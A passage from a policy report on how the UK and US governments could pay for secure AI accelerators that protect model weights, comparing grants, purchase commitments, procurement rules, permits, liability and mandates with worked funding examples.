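The Sovereign AI scheme comes closest. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, it started with up to £100 million and four challenges, one of which is to find ways to judge and reduce the security risks of AI agents. Its first contracts went to two British companies, Doubleword and Arondite (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*). The security challenge is about using agents safely, so it would not pay for a chip that protects model weights. Suppliers also keep their intellectual property, which attracts start-ups but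 means a company could refuse to license a useful protection to a competitor's customers.

A promising purchase by HMGCC, which develops technology for Britain's national security agencies, fell short of a commitment. When a bidder asked about money for a second phase, HMGCC Co-Creation (2026) replied that there was no commitment and that follow-on work would depend on the results of the first phase. A company could therefore meet every requirement and still have no customer. These terms may be acceptable for a six-month software prototype, but few companies would design a chip under them.

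In the United States, the Department of Energy runs some of the world's largest public supercomputers, and the Department of Defense has decades of experience with secure chips. The think tank IFP wants one of these departments to support its proposed pilot data centres. Either would be a better buyer than a civilian research service. Both keep secrets on their own machines and would suffer if the protection failed, so they would have a reason to look for failures that the specification had missed.

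A government should choose products for which its order would be large. Britain could hardly persuade Nvidia to redesign an accelerator for £250 million, but an order of that size could transform a start-up or a maker of devices that control traffic between secure networks. It could also benefit the leading labs indirectly. Fractile is reportedly in talks with Anthropic (The Next Web, *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*). If Fractile added a protection to win a public order and Anthropic then bought the same chip, Anthropic would get the protection too.

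The draft SL5 standard and the NIST draft on AI data centres could supply much of the specification, since they describe the attackers and weaknesses that matter. A buyer would still have to turn them into a test. The contract for an accelerator designed to shut out a compromised host computer might give 50 specialists the design documents, full control of the host and six months to try to extract model weights. The accelerator would pass if the specialists failed and the protection slowed it by less than 10%. The limit on slowdown matters because labs are unlikely to adopt a protection that makes their models much slower.

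The supplier would also have to offer the protection to every AI company at a published price. Otherwise taxpayers might pay for research that benefits only one company's customers. The vaccine commitment capped prices for a similar reason.

### Purchasing rules and faster permits

Governments can also reward security without promising a new purchase. In Section 1513 of the US defence law for 2026, Congress told the Department of Defense to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI systems it buys. The requirements are to cover risks such as stolen models, tampering, weak supply chains and disloyal staff, and to become stricter as the potential damage increases. The department can write them into its contracts.

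Labs would have a direct reason to comply, since those that didn't could lose business with the department. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But to keep a contract of that size, a lab would be much more likely to buy existing products and tighten its own controls than to pay for a new accelerator. Section 1513 therefore helps with adoption more than with research.

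Under Special Compute Zones, another IFP proposal, the US government would help companies build very large AI data centres faster in selected areas, with quicker permits and easier access to power. In return, the companies would accept strict security requirements. If a data centre earned $1 billion a year in profit, opening six months earlier could be worth up to $500 million to its owner, which is more than most governments would offer in cash for security.

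Free riding is also less of a problem with permits. Each company needs its own permit, so it can't benefit from the security measures a competitor promised. But a company will promise only what it knows how to build. A zone could require shielded rooms and separate networks today, but requiring an accelerator that nobody sells would keep companies away.

The US government has given up some of its leverage over data centre security. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres and attached security conditions. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and told agencies to speed up permits for data centres, without attaching comparable conditions. Companies have little reason to accept security conditions in return for faster permits that they get anyway. Britain's AI Growth Zones, which DSIT says have attracted £28 billion of private investment,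 offer similar help, and the British government could attach security conditions to future sites.

### What $120 million would do for the five companies

In the earlier example, four of five AI companies each pay $25 million a year for three years to fund a $300 million research programme worth $80 million to each of the five. To join, a company has to be at least 83% sure the programme will be completed.

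Suppose a government adds $120 million. If it pays this as a grant of $40 million a year, each member's payment falls to $15 million a year. A member then gains $35 million if the programme is completed and loses $15 million if it collapses after a year. Joining is worthwhile if 35p > 15(1 − p), where p is the probability of completion, so p must be above 30%.

If the government pays on delivery instead, each member still pays $25 million a year but gets $30 million back at the end. The gain from completion is again $35 million, but the possible loss stays at $25 million, so p must be above 42%. If members think the government has only a 50% chance of paying, they count the $30 million as $15 million, and p must be above 56%.

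| $120 million of public money | Confidence needed with four members | Confidence needed with three members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | Never worthwhile |
| Grant during the work | 30% | 50% |
| Paid on delivery | 42% | 63% |
| Paid on delivery, believed half the time | 56% | Never worthwhile |

The public money also makes it easier to free ride. Three members can now cover the remaining $180 million for $60 million each, which is less than the $80 million each would gain. If all four members are confident enough, one of them can leave and expect the other three to finish the programme, so two companies would benefit without paying instead of one.

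The government could try to prevent this by paying only if all five companies join. With a grant, each would pay $36 million and gain $44 million. If one left, the other four would lose the public money and would again have to be 83% sure of completion to go ahead. If they were less sure than that, the programme would end and the company that left would lose its own benefit, so each company would have good reason to stay. But the companies have to believe that the government would let a valuable programme end because one of them refused, and ministers who had already announced it might well pay anyway.

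A grant looks like better value in the table because the government takes more of the risk. A promise to pay on delivery would have to be worth $213 million to make members join at 30% confidence. If the chance of completion really is 30%, both methods cost the government $64 million on average, because a failed programme would still use up $40 million of the grant. The choice therefore depends less on average cost than on whether companies trust the promise, how cheaply they can borrow while they wait, and whether officials choose projects well.

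The risk of technical failure makes grants more attractive to the companies. Suppose the partners are certain to finish the work, but the research has a 50% chance of success. With a grant, all five will join, since each pays $36 million for an expected benefit of $40 million. If the government pays only for success, each pays $60 million for a 50% chance of $104 million, an expected benefit of $52 million, so joining isn't worth it. A government could use grants for the early, uncertain research and promise a purchase once the idea works. The US government moved in this direction after BioShield's first large contract failed.

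### Small orders and short-lived departments

Public demand for AI chips is tiny compared with private demand. In February 2026 Amazon told investors it expected to invest about $200 billion that year. At that rate it spends the equivalent of Britain's £146.8 million in about eight hours, though not all of it on chips. A chip maker that has to choose between a feature for Amazon and one for AIRR will choose Amazon's.

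This is a good argument against trying to buy influence over the largest suppliers, and the US defence department's experience with IBM and GlobalFoundries supports it. It applies less to small suppliers and specialised products. A first order can also be worth more to a supplier than its price if other customers trust the buyer's tests. A bank can't spend six months attacking a chip, but it could rely on one that government specialists had attacked for that long without breaking. For this to work, the government would have to publish enough of the results for others to judge them.

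Political commitments are also fragile. After DSIT promised to buy the chips, the prime minister disbanded it, as Coleman and Lawrence note in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. DSIT's successor still signed the contracts, which is encouraging. But more than a year passed between the announcement and the award, and companies had no enforceable contract during that time, so they could reasonably have doubted that the money would come.

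UKRI (2026), Britain's public research funder, had prepared to invite bids for a £275 million supercomputer. After new government guidance on national security, it decided that the contract was exempt from the usual procurement law and cancelled the planned process. Such exemptions could help a buyer of AI security keep parts of its specification secret, but a company that had prepared for an open competition would have to start again.

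Governments that budget yearly can still make longer commitments. A £10.5 million public contract for research on AI measurement runs for four years, from April 2026 to March 2030, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*. The best protection for a supplier is a signed contract with money already set aside and compensation if the government cancels. Governments dislike such terms because they can't then spend the money on something more urgent, but that same restriction would lead suppliers to trust the commitment.

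### Specifying and testing security

A chip that passes a test may still be insecure. Fifty specialists with six months are a serious threat, but the SL5 standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. A state could also find a weakness the test did not cover, or bribe someone at the factory. Suppliers would learn to pass the test, and some might neglect whatever it left out.

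No buyer can remove this problem, but several measures would reduce it. The buyer could require a formal proof of the most important parts, such as the logic that keeps the host out of the accelerator's memory, and attack tests to look for leaks the proof doesn't cover. It could also hold back a fifth of the price for two years and offer part of it to any researcher who breaks the protection. Outsiders would then have a reason to keep looking, though the supplier would wait longer for full payment. An independent panel would have to decide what counts as a break, because the government could save millions by ruling that there was one.

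The US government has tried to buy security by specification before. In 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book, and government specialists evaluated products against them. The computer company DEC spent much of the 1980s developing a system for the highest grade, then cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few customers. Evaluations could take years, so approved products were often out of date. Many agencies bought ordinary systems with more features instead.

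The Orange Book gave DEC a detailed specification, and the government wanted secure computers, but DEC had no guaranteed orders. A binding commitment to buy might have saved the product, but it might also have left agencies with expensive computers that their staff didn't want to use.

Specifications for AI hardware could age even faster. If a government specified a particular memory design in 2026, chip makers might have a better one by delivery in 2029. The buyer can avoid this by specifying what attackers must not be able to do and leaving the design to the supplier. Attack methods will change too, especially as AI models become better at finding flaws. A contract that demands protection against whatever attacks exist in 2029 would be very risky for a supplier. A contract that fixes the access, staff and budget of the attackers in the security test, but lets them use the latest tools,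 would be more predictable. The government could pay extra if it later made the test harder.

### Money that companies might have spent anyway

Fractile and OLIX had raised more than £320 million between them by June 2026, six months before the government awarded its contracts, including £165 million that Fractile raised in May. Private investors were willing to fund fast AI chips, so some of the public money may replace theirs. But the government had announced its commitment in November 2025, and the prospect of a public customer may have helped attract investors. Nobody outside the companies can separate these effects without knowing what the investors would have done otherwise.

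A government that paid for shared security research would displace little joint private spending, because the leading labs have pooled so little money for it. It might still displace security work inside individual companies, particularly as labs gain stronger reasons to protect their own models. A chip maker that was about to add a security feature could also delay it to wait for the subsidy.

The buyer could reduce this risk by asking labs to order some of the chips themselves. If Anthropic and Google committed to buying two chips for every one the government bought, taxpayers would know that the protection was worth something to its main users. This would bring back the problem of getting competitors to agree, but each lab could more easily justify buying a product it can use than paying into a common research budget.

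### Liability, mandates and public laboratories

A government could make companies pay for the harm they cause instead of paying them to improve security. In the earlier example of a single AI company, full liability would raise its security budget from $12.4 million to $34.7 million, the best level for society. But if courts could trace only a fifth of outsiders' losses to the company, it would raise its budget to $18.3 million. A large enough theft could also cause more damage than the company could pay for.

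Liability wouldn't stop free riding on research either. In the five-company example, outsiders would gain $400 million from the programme. If the companies were fully liable and shared the liability equally, each would value the programme at $160 million instead of $80 million. Two companies could then fund the whole programme, and the other three would benefit without paying. The programme would be much more likely to go ahead, but the companies would still have to agree on who pays.

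Mandatory standards are a stronger alternative because they apply to everyone, including companies that contributed nothing to the research. They also require companies to adopt the resulting technology, while a purchase leaves adoption to the market. The usual objection is that a government can't require a product that nobody has invented, but the US Congress came close in 1970, when it required a 90% cut in some emissions from new cars by 1975. Car makers had no practical way to do this yet. Regulators postponed the deadline, but their temporary limits were strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters.

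That mandate worked partly because an inspector could measure a car's exhaust. Like a public purchase, a mandate for secure accelerators would need a reliable test. It could also push AI companies to build elsewhere if it applied in only one country, and a missed deadline would be awkward for a government unwilling to shut down its data centres.

A purchase followed by a mandate could work well. The government could buy the first secure accelerators and announce that all large AI data centres must use comparable protection two years after a product passes the test. Chip makers would then expect a market many times larger than the public order. The first supplier would have a head start, and labs would have to pay for the protection whether or not they wanted it. But chip makers would believe the promise only if they thought the government was willing to enforce the mandate against some of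 the world's largest companies.

If no company is ready to make the product, a publicly funded research organisation may be a better first step. One option is a focused research organisation, a non-profit that hires a full-time team to solve one technical problem, usually within a fixed number of years. It could publish its results for every chip maker to use. It would also suit research in which one good team matters more than many small contributions, and work could begin without anyone having to predict the market. But it can't put a new protection into Nvidia's next accelerator. CHERI, for example, had excellent public research and still struggled to find chip makers and customers.

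A public laboratory could be most useful for developing the test. Britain already has a Scaling Inference Lab, where start-ups can try out new chips in complete computing systems. EconoTimes reports that ARIA, a government research agency, lists £70 million of public money for it. That is almost four times the budget of the entire hardware security programme. The Secure Hardware Lab could do similar work for security. The second phase of the AIRR supercomputer is due to start running in the financial year 2029–30, and suppliers would need the details of the test long before then to design chips that could pass it.
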